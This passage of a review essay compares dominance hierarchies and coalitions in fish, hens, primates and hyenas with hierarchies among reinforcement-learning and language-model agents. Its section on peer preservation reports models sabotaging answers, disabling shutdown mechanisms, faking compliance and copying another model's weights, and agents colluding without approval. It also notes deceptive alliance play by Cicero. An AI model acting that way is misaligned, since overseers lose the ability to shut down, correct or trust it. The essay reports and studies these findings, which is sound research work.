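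Evidence from real animals partly supports these models. Bekoff (2000) found that young coyotes matched a modified version of Dugatkin's model well, with winner effects among high-ranking pups, loser effects among low-ranking pups and neither among those in the middle. In *Self organizing dominance hierarchies in a wild primate population*, Franz, McLean and colleagues tested for both effects among male baboons at Amboseli in Kenya and reported the first evidence from a wild population that a hierarchy partly organises itself. Self-organisation is hard to confirm in the field because a male that keeps winning may simply be strong.

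### Putting the same fish together twice

Chase, Tovey and colleagues (2002) tested the two explanations in *Individual differences versus social dynamics in the formation of animal dominance hierarchies*. They let groups of cichlid fish form hierarchies, separated the fish for two weeks, long enough for them to forget one another, and then put the same groups back together. If a hierarchy reflects differences the fish bring with them, the same order should return.

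Chase and Lindquist report that when isolated pairs of fish met twice, the same fish dominated both times in 94% of pairs. In groups of four, the same fish dominated both times in only 75% of pairs, and 73% of the groups formed a different order the second time. All four fish changed rank in 18% of groups, according to the *pecking order press release* that accompanied the later paper.

The old order returned more often than chance would predict. Four fish can be ranked in 24 ways, so random reshuffling would have restored the old order in about 4% of groups, compared with the 27% observed, and changed every fish's rank in 37.5%, compared with 18%. But if each of the six pairs in a group had repeated its result as reliably as the isolated pairs did, about 69% of groups would have kept their order (0.94⁶). Chase and colleagues concluded that differences between the fish play a significant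 part, but that high proportions of linear hierarchies also require social interaction.

The loser effect, the most obvious explanation, was weak in groups. In another cichlid experiment, fish that had lost before lost again in 87% of contests in isolated pairs. In groups of four, they lost 59% of contests, which was not distinguishable from chance. An effect measured in pairs may therefore be a poor predictor of what happens even in a group of four.

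These results probably depend on how different the animals are. *Behavioural and neural correlates of social hierarchy formation in a sex-changing fish* found that hierarchies formed rapidly and that larger fish took the higher ranks. Chance events will rarely reverse the result when one rival is much bigger, but the order of early meetings may matter more when rivals are closely matched. AI agents that start as copies of one model would be an extreme case of close matching.

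Chase and Lindquist also looked at how linear hierarchies recover after they become nonlinear. They used records of every attack over 12 hours in 14 groups of four hens, and treated the latest attack in each pair as the current state of that relationship. About half the groups became nonlinear at least once. Of the 56 trios of hens, 15 formed a cycle at some point. All but one of these later became linear again, and the exception arose shortly before observation ended. The median cycle lasted 2 minutes and 4 seconds, while a linear trio kept its arrangement for over 49 minutes.

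Chase and Lindquist propose that small groups stay linear because cycles break up much faster than they form. If a cycle breaks with probability *α* at each step and a line turns into a cycle with probability *β*, a trio spends *α*/(*α* + *β*) of its time in a line. Larger groups need a higher ratio of *α* to *β*, because a single cyclic trio makes the whole group nonlinear. With *α* at 0.95, a simulated group of five was linear about 90% of the time when *β* was 0.008, but a group of seven needed a *β* of 0.002 to match that. The model describes the hens well but explains little, because a group whose cycles vanish quickly will be mostly linear whatever makes them vanish. Chase and Lindquist suggest that animals may notice cycles among their companions, but acknowledge that no experiment has shown this.

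Movement is a simpler mechanism that could keep ranks stable. Hemelrijk (2000), in *Towards the integration of social dominance and spatial structure*, modelled dominance in DomWorld, a virtual world whose artificial inhabitants attack or flee by fixed rules. *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure* uses DomWorld to test whether position in space could account for the stability of hens' hierarchies, which winner and loser effects alone could not explain. The idea is that losers flee and end up at the edge of the group, while dominant individuals cluster in the centre. Animals then mostly meet others of similar rank, so a low-ranking animal has few chances to defeat a high-ranking one.

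### Whom animals attack

Ranks last only as long as the animals keep acting on them. Hobson, Mønster and DeDeo (2018), in *Aggression heuristics underlie animal dominance hierarchies*, compared how 172 groups from 85 species distributed their aggression. In 133 groups (77%), the pattern was consistent with animals attacking anyone below them, however far below. In 13% of groups, animals concentrated on rivals just below themselves, which the researchers call "close competitors", and in 9% they concentrated on animals far below, which the researchers call bullying. One group fitted none of the three patterns.

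The most common pattern, attacking lower-ranked animals indiscriminately, requires very little knowledge. Hobson and colleagues simulated groups of ten in which each animal knew only its own record of wins and losses and did not know whom it was fighting. Most of these groups still appeared to follow that pattern. With realistic winner and loser effects, the close-competitors pattern appeared in fewer than 2% of simulated groups and bullying in at most 2.3%. Groups that show either of these two patterns therefore probably have some information about relative rank, though it could come from a visible signal rather than from memory of who beat whom.

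The data record who won each fight but usually not who started it, and the researchers calculated ranks from the same interactions. Some tendency for animals to direct aggression at lower-ranked ones is therefore built into the results. The contrast between near and distant targets is more informative, because the ranking method does not determine how far down the hierarchy an animal aims.

Attacking the animal just below makes sense if the aggressor is defending its rank, since that rival is the most likely to take it. Attacking the weakest is safer but protects the aggressor's rank less directly. Groups of the same species can follow different patterns, as they did in 46% of the 37 species with at least two classified groups. Of ten yellow baboon groups, five attacked lower-ranked animals indiscriminately and five targeted close competitors. In *Risk-taking incentives predict aggression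 heuristics in female gorillas*, the choice of target depended on the social environment and the individual's needs.

Patterns of aggression can also change as members of a group get to know each other. Hobson and DeDeo (2015), in *Social Feedback and the Emergence of Rank in Animal Society*, studied two newly formed groups of captive monk parakeets. Aggression became ordered after about a week, and from then on the birds preferred to attack others close to them in rank. They had to learn or create these ranks before they could use them to choose whom to attack.

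### Ranks that pass from mother to daughter

In spotted hyenas and many macaques, a young female usually ends up just below her mother and above the females her mother outranks, even those that are bigger and older than she is. Her mother and other relatives back her in disputes, and the others come to yield to her even when her relatives are absent. *The Neural Circuit Architecture of Social Hierarchy in Rodents and Primates* notes that among primates in general, high-ranking animals tend to have high-ranking mothers but also to be larger and older, so descent is only one influence on rank.

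Inheritance lets a hierarchy outlast its members. Even if the original contests took place generations ago, a newcomer still finds that some companions yield to her and others do not, and she can learn her rank from how they treat her. She need not be stronger than the females below her, or want to outrank them.

### Six agents that learn to play Chicken

Animals' bodies, genes and relatives can all affect their contests, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to rank. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that have none of these. The agents were small neural networks that had never processed human writing, so any ranks they formed could not have come from text.

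The agents played Chicken, which has the same structure as the Hawk–Dove game. Two doves get 0 each. A hawk that meets a dove gets 5 and the dove gets −2. Two hawks get −10 each. In each episode, the program randomly paired six agents, and each pair played one round. An agent's only input was its opponent's ID number. It had no record of earlier rounds, so anything it learned about an opponent had to be stored in its network's weights. Each agent had its own network, which a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO adjusted after every 512 episodes to increase that agent's own reward.

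The payoffs show why two such agents come to behave differently. If an opponent plays hawk with probability *p*, playing hawk earns 5 − 15*p* on average and playing dove earns −2*p*. These are equal when *p* is 5/13, or about 38%. Suppose agent 1 plays hawk in 45% of their meetings and agent 2 plays hawk in 35%. Agent 1 earns more by playing hawk (−0.25 against −0.7), and agent 2 earns more by playing dove (−0.9 against −1.75). As both learn, agent 1 plays hawk more often and agent 2 plays dove more often, which strengthens each agent's incentive to continue. If both played hawk at exactly 5/13, neither would have a reason to change, but any small chance deviation would start this process.

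Rachum and colleagues counted one agent as dominant over another if it played hawk at least 55 percentage points more often when the two met. They trained 300 populations. In each of the sample populations they describe, every pair developed a dominance relationship, and the agents' overall rates of playing hawk settled at roughly even intervals from the bottom rank to the top. The 300 populations produced 248 distinct hierarchies, none of which appeared more than three times. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle. If each pair had settled its relationship independently, about 293 of the 300 populations would have had one.

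Which agent reached the top was apparently arbitrary. Three hundred random draws from the 720 possible rank orders would give about 245 different ones, close to the number that appeared. This doesn't show whether the agents' starting points or their early meetings decided the order, because each network presumably started with its own random weights, and a slight initial leaning towards hawk might have been enough. One could test this with Chase's procedure, by restarting the same six networks with a different series of pairings and seeing whether the same order returned.

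### Who gains from the order

An agent that dominates *m* of the other five earns 5 against each of them and −2 against each of the rest. Its average is therefore (5*m* − 2(5 − *m*))/5, or (7*m* − 10)/5.

| Agents dominated | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward per meeting | 5.0 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −2.0 |

The six agents average 1.5. Without ranks, they would average −0.77 if each played hawk 5/13 of the time, and 0 if they all always played dove. The hierarchy leaves every agent except the bottom one better off than if they all mixed hawk and dove this way, though the second from the bottom gains very little. The bottom two do worse than they would in a group of doves.

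The benefit to the group depends on the payoffs chosen for the game. Unequal outcomes create extra reward because a hawk and a dove together earn 3, while two doves together earn nothing. If a hawk earned 2 against a dove instead of 5, the game would still be Chicken, but a ranked group would average 0, the same as a group of doves. This experiment therefore cannot support the claim that hierarchies benefit groups of agents.

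Two agents would also have earned 1.5 each by taking turns at playing hawk, but each saw only its opponent's number, so it could not tell whose turn it was. Agents with a memory or a way to talk could agree to alternate, and might then share the gains without stable ranks.

The bottom agent yields for the same reason as a subordinate in the Hawk–Dove game, because fighting back would get it −10 instead of −2. The dominant agent would also get −10, so enforcing the order can hurt it too. Rachum and colleagues describe this as a form of punishment, but the dominant agent need not intend to punish. It plays hawk because that has earned it 5 in the past. If a subordinate kept fighting back in more than 38% of meetings, dove would eventually become the better choice for the dominant agent, but the subordinate would suffer heavy losses along the way, and training usually teaches it to stop.

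### Recognition and newcomers

Rachum and colleagues then made it harder for the agents to tell one another apart by replacing the opponent's number with a random one at a set probability. They trained ten populations at each of 11 levels of accuracy. The more accurately agents could identify their opponents, the more the two members of a pair came to differ in how often they played hawk.

This is expected from the payoffs. An agent that cannot recognise its opponents has to treat them all alike, so the best it can do is become a hawk or a dove towards everybody. With these payoffs, two permanent hawks and four permanent doves would be stable, because a hawk would average 2 and would get −0.4 if it switched, while a dove would average −0.8 and would get −1 if it switched. The hawks would be trained winners, in the sense used for birds, and would clash whenever they met. Some inequality can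 therefore arise without recognition, but not a full order from first to sixth.

Untrained agents that join an established group can reproduce the dominance relationships of the agents they replace. Rachum and colleagues took ten populations that had already formed hierarchies and replaced some of the agents with untrained ones, giving each newcomer the number of the agent it replaced. After training, they checked whether the relationship between each pair of newcomers matched the one between their predecessors. In groups of two experienced agents and four newcomers, the median match was 80%, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

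Winner and loser effects offer an explanation of how experienced agents could influence a meeting between two newcomers without taking part in it. An experienced agent plays hawk against numbers that used to rank below it and dove against numbers that used to rank above it. A newcomer with a high-ranking number therefore meets doves, learns that playing hawk is rewarded, and may then play hawk against opponents it has had less practice with. That would be natural in a neural network, where a change that raises the rate of playing hawk against one opponent often raises it against others.

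A rough calculation agrees with this explanation. If two experienced agents hold random places in the old order, at least one of them will stand between the two newcomers in half of all newcomer pairs, on average. If the newcomers reproduced the old relationship in those pairs and settled the rest at random, they would match the old order in 75% of pairs on average, with a median of five pairs out of six, which is close to the observed 80%. The same carry-over could explain why cycles were so rare in the original populations. It would also mean that recognition does not cancel winner and loser effects in these networks, although it did in Dugatkin and Earley's simulations. Measuring how a newly trained agent first treats an unfamiliar opponent would test the explanation directly.

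The process resembles rank inheritance in hyenas and macaques because the group's habits determine the newcomer's rank. It is perhaps even closer to inheriting an office, since the experienced agents respond to a number and would treat any agent with that number the same way.

### Comparisons with hens, mice and other models

Rachum and colleagues compared their agents with data on 14 groups of four hens and found that in both, individuals tended to keep their rank, whether high or low. This is weak evidence that the same process was at work, because they made the comparison by eye and included only populations of agents that had formed a linear hierarchy. They also compared 30 populations of 12 agents with 20 groups of 12 male mice, which other researchers had observed for 22 days. In both, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to be part of a dominance cycle.

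The agents' likeness to mice is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose the learning speed that made the agents most similar to mice. Almost any nearly linear order would also have middle ranks that are part of cycles more often than the ends. For example, if the animal ranked seventh starts to beat the one ranked third, every animal from third to seventh becomes part of a cycle. In preliminary runs with faster learning, agents held a rank for some time and then moved to another, as hens sometimes do. This suggests that the stability of the main result also depends on the training settings.

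SocDom, a model published by the biologist Olof Leimar in 2021, produces similar results. It also uses reinforcement learning, but without neural networks. Its individuals differ in fighting ability, and the traits that govern how they learn evolve over generations. Leimar wanted to reproduce the behaviour of real animals, whereas Rachum and colleagues wanted to find the simplest conditions under which ranks would appear.

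*Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* simulates animals that are harmed by fighting. A pair typically settled its relationship in its first contest, and most of the damage came early. Fighting did more damage when a larger share of reproduction depended on rank and when more of that share went to the top ranks. Middle-ranked animals generally fought most while the hierarchy was forming, although the lowest-ranked often suffered the most damage. The corresponding prediction for agents is that conflict will be worst when a group first forms and where the top position brings much more reward than the others.

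DomWorld produces hierarchies without any reward, since its agents don't try to maximise anything. Mao and Tino (2026), in *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*, also obtained lasting hierarchies from fixed rules. In their model, members inherit ability mainly from the stronger parent, and more able members are more likely to lead. Random changes in ability between generations mattered more for maintaining the hierarchy than differences in the first generation did. They measured the direction of influence, which is closer to leadership than to dominance. Because hierarchies can form without reward, finding a neat one among AI agents would not by itself show that reward had produced it.

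Pairs of agents also split into different roles without Rachum and colleagues' algorithm or their abstract game. *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025) describes two agents trained with deep Q-learning to cross to opposite sides of a space without colliding. Both had the same task, but one learned to go straight while the other learned to step out of the way. With only two agents, this experiment cannot show how a whole hierarchy forms.

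### What the game leaves out

Rachum and colleagues designed their game, Chicken Coop, to meet all five conditions for a hierarchy. Agents can only be aggressive or give way, and can't work on a task, trade, share or look for reward elsewhere. The experiment is therefore good evidence that incentives are enough to produce ranks without human text, but it doesn't show how often real tasks provide such incentives.

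It also shows dominance without much status-seeking. Each episode ended after one round, so training rewarded an agent for the result of that meeting and not for any rank it might gain later. A dominant agent had learned that playing hawk brought reward against opponents with certain numbers. It had no reason to accept a loss now to intimidate an opponent later, as an ambitious animal might. Rachum and colleagues suggest that such behaviour could appear under training methods that let an agent take account of how its opponents learn. An agent might then try to teach the others to yield to it, which would be status-seeking in the full sense.

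LLM agents differ from these six networks in ways that could either hinder or speed up the formation of ranks. They usually work as copies of one model, and their weights do not change during a job, so one copy cannot gradually learn to dominate another, as agent 1 did, unless developers train them separately or give them a lasting memory. But they can recognise names, read about past encounters and reason about who is likely to yield, so they might settle into ranks much faster than the networks, which needed many rounds of collisions. Rachum and colleagues propose adding reinforcement learning to groups of LLM agents to see whether similar hierarchies form. The result would be weak evidence about agents at work unless the experiment gave them real alternatives to competing, including taking turns.

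## Coalitions for and against high rank, among primates and among language models

The agents in Rachum and colleagues' game met two at a time, so none could help another. Many social animals, however, join in each other's fights. Individuals that act together against another in a conflict form a coalition, and partners that do so repeatedly have an alliance. A weak animal with enough support can outrank a strong one, so rank depends on who will come to an animal's aid as well as on how well it fights.

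### Why weaker rivals combine and then fall out

Suppose that three animals, A, B and C, have strengths of 5, 4 and 3 and compete for 12 units of food each season. Allies add their strengths together, and the stronger side always wins. When each fights alone, A eats 9 units, B eats 2 and C eats 1. B and C together have a strength of 7, so they can defeat A, leave it 1 unit and share the other 11, which is 8 more than their combined total when fighting alone. If A had a strength of 8, B and C would lose even as allies.

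Say B takes 7 of the 11 units and C takes 4. A can now offer C a better deal:

| | A eats | B eats | C eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| B and C against A | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| A and C against B | 4 | 1 | 7 |

B is now at the bottom and can make an offer of its own. No division of the food would end the bargaining. To do that, a division would have to give every pair at least the 11 units the pair could take by force, so the totals for the three pairs would have to add up to at least 33. But each animal belongs to two pairs, so the totals always add up to twice the food, or 24.

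Losses from fighting can make a pact last, and a loss too small to protect an unequal pact can protect an equal one. Suppose that each attacker loses 2.5 units in overthrowing a rival. B and C still gain by attacking A. If their pact is unequal, A can then lure C away, since C would end up with 4.5 units instead of 4 and A with 1.5 instead of 1. If B and C share equally, however, C already has 5.5 units and would need more than 8 to gain by switching. A would need more than 3.5, and the two would have only 11 to share, so the equal pact survives. If each attacker lost more than 4 units, B and C would not attack in the first place, and A would keep its rank even though together they could beat it.

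C, the weakest, belongs to both pacts in the table. The sociologist Theodore Caplow argued in 1956 that we should expect this in such a trio. His reasoning was that B prefers C to A as a partner because B can dominate C afterwards, whereas A would dominate B.

### Three male chimpanzees at Arnhem

In *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982), the primatologist Frans de Waal described a series of such pacts in a colony at a zoo in Arnhem in the Netherlands. In 1976 a male named Luit challenged the ageing leader, Yeroen, who relied on support from the females. A younger male, Nikkie, attacked females who might have helped Yeroen, and Luit took the top position. Yeroen then sided with Nikkie, and in 1977 they displaced Luit. Nikkie became the top male, but he needed Yeroen's support and let him mate. In 1980 that alliance broke down and Luit returned to the top. Soon afterwards he died of wounds from a night-time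 fight with the other two.

Yeroen was in the same position as C. He could no longer lead, but his support decided which of the others would. He backed the rival who needed him more, as Caplow's argument predicts. Still, this is one case involving three males who could not leave, and de Waal had to infer their strategies from the order of events.

Larger studies support part of this. *Social bonds provide multiple pathways to reproductive success in wild male chimpanzees* found that males who spent more time together in small parties were more likely to form coalitions. It also reports that among Assamese macaques, strong bonds and coalitions predicted which males would later rise in rank.

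Experiments on monkeys whose females inherit their ranks help to show whether allies cause an animal to rise or are attracted to an animal that is already rising. *Peace Lessons from an Unlikely Source* reports that dominant females could not keep their positions when researchers reduced the number of relatives present, so support is a cause of rank, at least in these monkeys.

### Hyenas that rise with their allies

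Female spotted hyenas also inherit their ranks. Strauss and Holekamp studied how some of them move up in *Social alliances improve rank and fitness in convention-based societies* (2019). They used 27 years of records from four clans in Kenya, covering 12,505 aggressive interactions among 249 adult females. Only about 14% of yearly rank assignments involved a reversal, but 43% of females changed rank through a reversal at some point.

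The records included 533 coalitions in which two females attacked a third. In 464 of them, both attackers already outranked their target. The target outranked both attackers in only 33, and two-thirds of these took place in the year an attacker overtook the target or the year before. Pairs that had formed more coalitions together were more likely to attack upwards, and females that often fought alongside their three main allies were more likely to rise. A pair's total number of coalitions with all partners predicted little, so a few dependable allies apparently mattered more than a general readiness to join fights.

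The most extreme case was a female hyena named Waffles. According to PBS's *For Hyenas, Climbing the Social Ladder is Easier with Friends*, she was physically unremarkable and started as the lowest-ranking female in her clan, but reached the top within about a year with her allies' help. Many such challenges involve little violence. Two females with bristling tails walk shoulder to shoulder towards a superior, who either stands her ground or crouches in submission.

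Strauss and Holekamp assigned ranks once a year, so their data often cannot show whether a coalition came before or after a reversal. They also lacked complete family trees, so they could not tell how many of the strongest alliances were between relatives. But their data do show that coalitions usually defended the existing order, with 14 attacks on lower-ranking females for every attack on a higher-ranking one. A strong hyena born to low rank seldom fights her way up alone, perhaps because she would have to beat her superiors' allies as well.

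### Female bonobos against larger males

Male bonobos are larger than females, yet females often outrank them. Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Drivers of female power in bonobos*, combined 30 yearly records from six wild communities and found that females won 61% of 1,786 conflicts with males. The figure ranged from 18% in one community and year to 100% in another, which let the researchers test three explanations.

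One explanation relies on winner and loser effects. In Hemelrijk's DomWorld model, females rank higher when the group has more males, because males then fight each other more and the frequent losers drop below some of the females. Vervet monkeys, capuchins and several other species fit this prediction. But among bonobos, the proportion of males had no detectable relation to how often females won. Neither did how often several females showed signs of fertility at once, which would be expected to weaken males' control over mating and so strengthen the females' position.

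The evidence supported only the coalition explanation. Female bonobos won more conflicts with males in communities and years where they formed more coalitions, and 85% of those coalitions were against males. Females usually leave the community they were born in, so many of these allies are not relatives.

The analysis of coalitions used only 15 yearly records from five communities, and the strength of the result depended on statistical choices. For the share of conflicts that females won, the p-value was below 0.001 in one version and 0.059 in another. Causation could also run the other way, if females attack males more readily where males already yield to them.

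If coalitions are why males yield to females, they must work mainly as a threat. In the community where coalitions were most common, observers saw one about every 11 days, and in another, only one in about 200 days of observation. Most of the time a male yields to a lone female, perhaps because others could join her.

### Groups that hold their strongest members down

B and C brought down A to take its place, but a group can also combine to keep that place empty. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in the 1990s that many hunter-gatherer bands are egalitarian because their members do this. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the ordinary members together dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. They may ridicule a boastful hunter, ignore his orders or move away from him. If he goes too far, they may kill him, a penalty Boehm describes as possible in even the smallest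 band. In his view, a moral community amounts to a political coalition, with roots in the coalitions of other primates.

Boehm, Herbert Gintis and Carel van Schaik later suggested that lethal weapons helped make this possible. A spear narrows the differences in strength, so nobody is strong enough to be safe from the rest.

The main rival to Boehm's account explains equality among foragers without coalitions. The anthropologist James Woodburn pointed out in 1982 that the most egalitarian foragers eat their food soon after they get it, store little and can easily move to another camp. A would-be ruler therefore has little to monopolise and cannot stop his subjects from leaving, and the models of contests over resources would predict weak ranks for those reasons alone. Boehm's account also has a free-rider problem, because whoever confronts a bully takes the risk while everyone benefits. Manvir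 Singh and Luke Glowacki objected in 2022 that small, mobile bands are a poor guide to how most people lived in the past, since foragers with rich fisheries sometimes had hereditary nobles and slaves. Critics also note that equality among adult men can coexist with their dominance over women.

These objections count more against Boehm's historical account than against his mechanism. People in such bands do join forces against bullies. But if they stop doing so wherever someone can store and guard wealth, their coalitions depend on the same conditions that determine rank in other animals.

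### Top-ranking animals that keep the peace

High-ranking animals can also restrain others. In policing, a bystander breaks up a fight without taking a side. In *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006) tested what happens without policing in a captive group of 84 pigtailed macaques. Three of the four adult males did most of the policing. They also received far more than their share of silent bared-teeth displays, which macaques use to acknowledge another's power. The researchers removed these three males for ten hours on randomly chosen days about two weeks apart.

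Removing three animals makes a social network smaller even if the others don't change their behaviour. Flack and colleagues therefore compared the days when the three males were removed with ordinary days from which they had deleted the males' data. Without the males, the remaining animals groomed and played with fewer partners and sat more within cliques. Aggression increased, and animals made up less often after fights. Removing a low-ranking female did not have these effects.

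These macaques seem to have needed their top males to keep order, though the experiment involved only one group and cannot fully separate the effects of policing from other effects of the males' presence. Other studies also found that high-ranking animals do most of the policing. *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees* (Rudolf von Rohr, Koski and colleagues, 2012) found that in a group with newly introduced females and a recent change of leader, only the two top males policed.

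Flack (2005) explored a reason for this. Policing may carry little risk for an animal when the group broadly agrees that it would win a fight involving many others, because the fighters then stop without challenging it. Flack and de Waal had predicted that rhesus macaques would police little because power among them is too evenly spread. But *Policing in Nonhuman Primates* counted 440 impartial interventions in seven rhesus groups, plus another 575 in which an animal took a side but gained nothing obvious, which the study also treats as policing.

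### The baboon troop that stayed mild

A hierarchy can also become milder without anyone enforcing restraint. *A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons* (Sapolsky and Share, 2004) describes a troop in Kenya whose more aggressive males competed with another troop each morning for food at a tourist lodge's rubbish pit. These males caught tuberculosis from infected meat, and all of them died between 1983 and 1986. They had made up 46% of the troop's adult males, and the males that survived were less aggressive.

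By 1993, none of the males who had survived the outbreak remained in the troop. Male baboons leave their birth troop at adolescence, and those who had since joined this one were nevertheless unusually mild. Sapolsky and Share compared them with males of another troop and with the same troop's males before the outbreak. In both comparison groups, about 80% of dominance interactions were between males more than two ranks apart. In such interactions, a high-ranking male is usually harassing one who poses no threat to him. The share was significantly lower in the mild troop. Its males also attacked females less, and its low-ranking males did not have the raised stress hormones found in low-ranking males before the outbreak.

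The males still had a hierarchy, about as stable as those in the comparison groups, and the top male kept his position for about a year, as elsewhere. But how much low-ranking males suffered had changed.

Sapolsky and Share considered several ways newcomers might have become mild. Newcomers to the mild troop were at first as rough with females as newcomers elsewhere, so the troop had probably not just attracted gentle males. Residents did not reward good behaviour or punish bad behaviour. But females groomed newcomers much sooner than females in the comparison troop did. Perhaps females were friendlier to all males because males rarely attacked them, and this calmed the newcomers, or perhaps the newcomers copied the residents. The troop's ratio of about two females to every male probably does not explain its mildness, because published data suggest that five other troops with similar or higher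 ratios behaved more like the ordinary troops.

The evidence comes from one accident and only five newcomers whom the researchers could follow from a known date, but it agrees with what Rachum and colleagues found when untrained agents joined established groups. Sapolsky and Share warn that one male who exploited the others' mildness might end it.

### Language models in games that reward alliances

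Language models can also form coalitions, but the ones they form in games are easy to misread. Any competent player will seek an alliance if the rules make it the winning move, and a model trained on many accounts of the game may be repeating what people do.

Both apply to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe. A unit can normally take a defended province only with another unit's support, and players begin with three or four units each, so they need one another's help. They negotiate in private, and nothing enforces their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Meta's Diplomacy team, 2022) reported that Meta's system Cicero played 40 online games against 82 people. Its average score was more than double theirs, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once.

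Cicero combined a language model with a planning program. The language model was trained on messages people sent in about 40,000 games, while the planner, which used reinforcement learning, predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's own. The team meant Cicero to be largely honest, but Peter Park and colleagues later pointed to a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England and then promised to protect England. France and Germany formed this coalition against a rival because of what each could contribute at that moment. Cicero had learned from human messages how to talk to allies, and having allies helped it win, so its success doesn't show whether either the training text or the game's incentives would have been enough alone.

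Games with hidden roles reveal less about how models choose allies. In *Hoodwinked* (2023), Aidan O'Gara had models play a text game in which one player is secretly a killer and the others vote on whom to banish. The rules put everyone except the killer on one side. More advanced models, up to GPT-4, were better killers than smaller ones in 18 of 24 comparisons, mainly because they argued more persuasively. The game was new but closely resembled Mafia, which people have discussed online for decades.

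Elimination games let players choose their allies. In a benchmark that Lech Mazur published in 2025, models talk in public and in private and vote one another out until two remain, and the eliminated players then choose the winner. Each player has one vote, so among three players any two can remove the third, as with A, B and C. The most capable model may be at a disadvantage if the others see it as the main threat. But a model that forms a voting pact is doing what the rules require, and it may know the format from the television programme *Survivor*. Testing whether models are inclined to ally would require varying the rules so that an alliance sometimes brings no advantage.

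### Teams without a rival

Much of the work on "coalitions" of language models concerns teams that form to do a job. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, gave six agents questions that called for mathematics, factual knowledge or logic. Two agents ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B. The agents took turns choosing whether to stay in their team or move to another. The teams counted as stable when no agent chose to move.

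Over 2,400 runs, 400 for each method, random teams were stable 28.3% of the time. Agents that stated which team they preferred reached 41.8%, less than the 52.1% reached by a simple rule of joining the team with the highest immediate payoff. Asking the agents to reason step by step raised the figure to 58.4%, and prompting them to compare skills and coordination costs raised it to 73.2%.

These figures measure consistency more than good judgement. In Guo and colleagues' formula, a team of *k* agents is worth the average of its best scores in the three skills, minus a coordination cost of 0.15*k*^1.3, and each member gets an equal share. With the published skill scores, an agent working alone gets between 0.51 and 0.57, while a member of any team gets less than 0.20, so every agent should leave its team. But the researchers tested stability by asking the agents what they preferred, so a team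 counted as stable if its members consistently said they would stay, even when leaving would have given them more.

The agents were also not competing with anyone, since no team gained by defeating another. They chose partners by skill because the prompt told them to. Teams of only GPT-4 agents (78.5%) or only Claude agents (81.2%) were more stable than mixed teams, but this does not show that agents preferred their own kind, because they had no other kind to choose. The experiment is relevant to how to organise a group of agents, but it provides almost no evidence about whether agents would form coalitions to gain rank.

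### Models that protect other models

Some models side with another model when no rule requires it and no user has asked for it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested models including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 in situations where another model faced shutdown. All of them acted to protect it in some way, by putting deliberate errors into their answers, changing settings to disable the shutdown, pretending to follow their instructions or copying the other model's weights elsewhere.

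Protecting the other model was not part of the task, so the behaviour cannot be explained as an attempt to succeed at it. Past relations between the models seem to have mattered. The Slop, a news site, reports that Gemini 3 Flash tampered with the shutdown mechanism 35% of the time for a model it had clashed with before, and nearly 100% for one it had reason to trust. An exchange of favours could explain the difference between those rates, but not why the model protected an adversary at all.

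Unlike in the alliances of chimpanzees and hyenas, the protected model need not do anything, so the two are not acting together, and the protector gains no rank. A model might protect another because it treats shutdown as a harm to be prevented, or because it was trained on stories in which machines protect one another. Such protection still matters for control because the model overrides the people in charge. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, connects this behaviour with a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's internal agents set up a message board and helped one another without approval.

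The replication also tested OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developers release versions from several stages of post-training. The tendency to protect other models was almost equally strong after training on example answers, after training on preferences and in the final version, although the form of misbehaviour changed. The tendency must therefore have come from pretraining or from the example answers, both of which train a model to imitate text. This favours the text account over one based on reward, at least for this behaviour in a small model.

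## Whether rank is wanted for itself or for what it brings

Waffles the hyena and Nikkie the chimpanzee rose to the top of their groups, but each may have wanted food or mates rather than rank itself. Repeated fights over food can produce a hierarchy even if no animal seeks rank.

An animal or AI agent that wants rank for itself should keep competing for it even when rank stops bringing benefits or the same benefits are easier to get another way, while one that wants only the benefits should lose interest.

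### Rank as a by-product of other conflicts

Isbell and Pruetz (1998) compared wild female vervets and patas monkeys, two African species. Vervet females had a clear hierarchy. Among patas females, fewer pairs ever clashed, and the lower-ranking female won 18% of the time. A smaller share of displacements among patas females were over food. This fits the idea that ranks come from fights over food, since females that wanted rank for itself could have fought for it anyway. But patas females may care less about rank than vervets do.

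Matlock (2013) watched vervet females in South Africa's Klein Karoo during a wet period and compared them with females studied there during a drought in 2009. The wet-period females competed less and showed no preference for grooming high-ranking partners. Rain should have made little difference if vervets valued high-ranking companions for their own sake. However, Forshaw (2011) found that Klein Karoo females competed over food but not over grooming partners, so the preference for high-ranking partners may be weak there in any season.

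In *The concept of social dominance*, Rowell (1974) questioned whether dominant animals do much to create the hierarchy. Ordinary learning from earlier encounters is enough to explain why observers can predict who will win the next one. Rowell added that the subordinate's behaviour usually determines what happens, and that the subordinate often starts the interaction, for instance by moving away before the other animal has done anything. A high-ranking animal could therefore owe its position to the caution of others.

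Later work supports part of Rowell's argument. Vervaecke and de Vries (2000) explain that researchers usually trust submission more than aggression as a sign of dominance, because an attack that the target ignores may not reflect a relationship that both animals acknowledge. Reddon (2019) found that subordinates of the cichlid fish *Neolamprologus pulcher* seem mainly concerned with being tolerated in the group, and may submit to avoid a serious fight. They help maintain the hierarchy for reasons unrelated to wanting rank. Still, Rowell's argument explains better how a hierarchy lasts than how it begins, because subordinates must have something to be cautious about.

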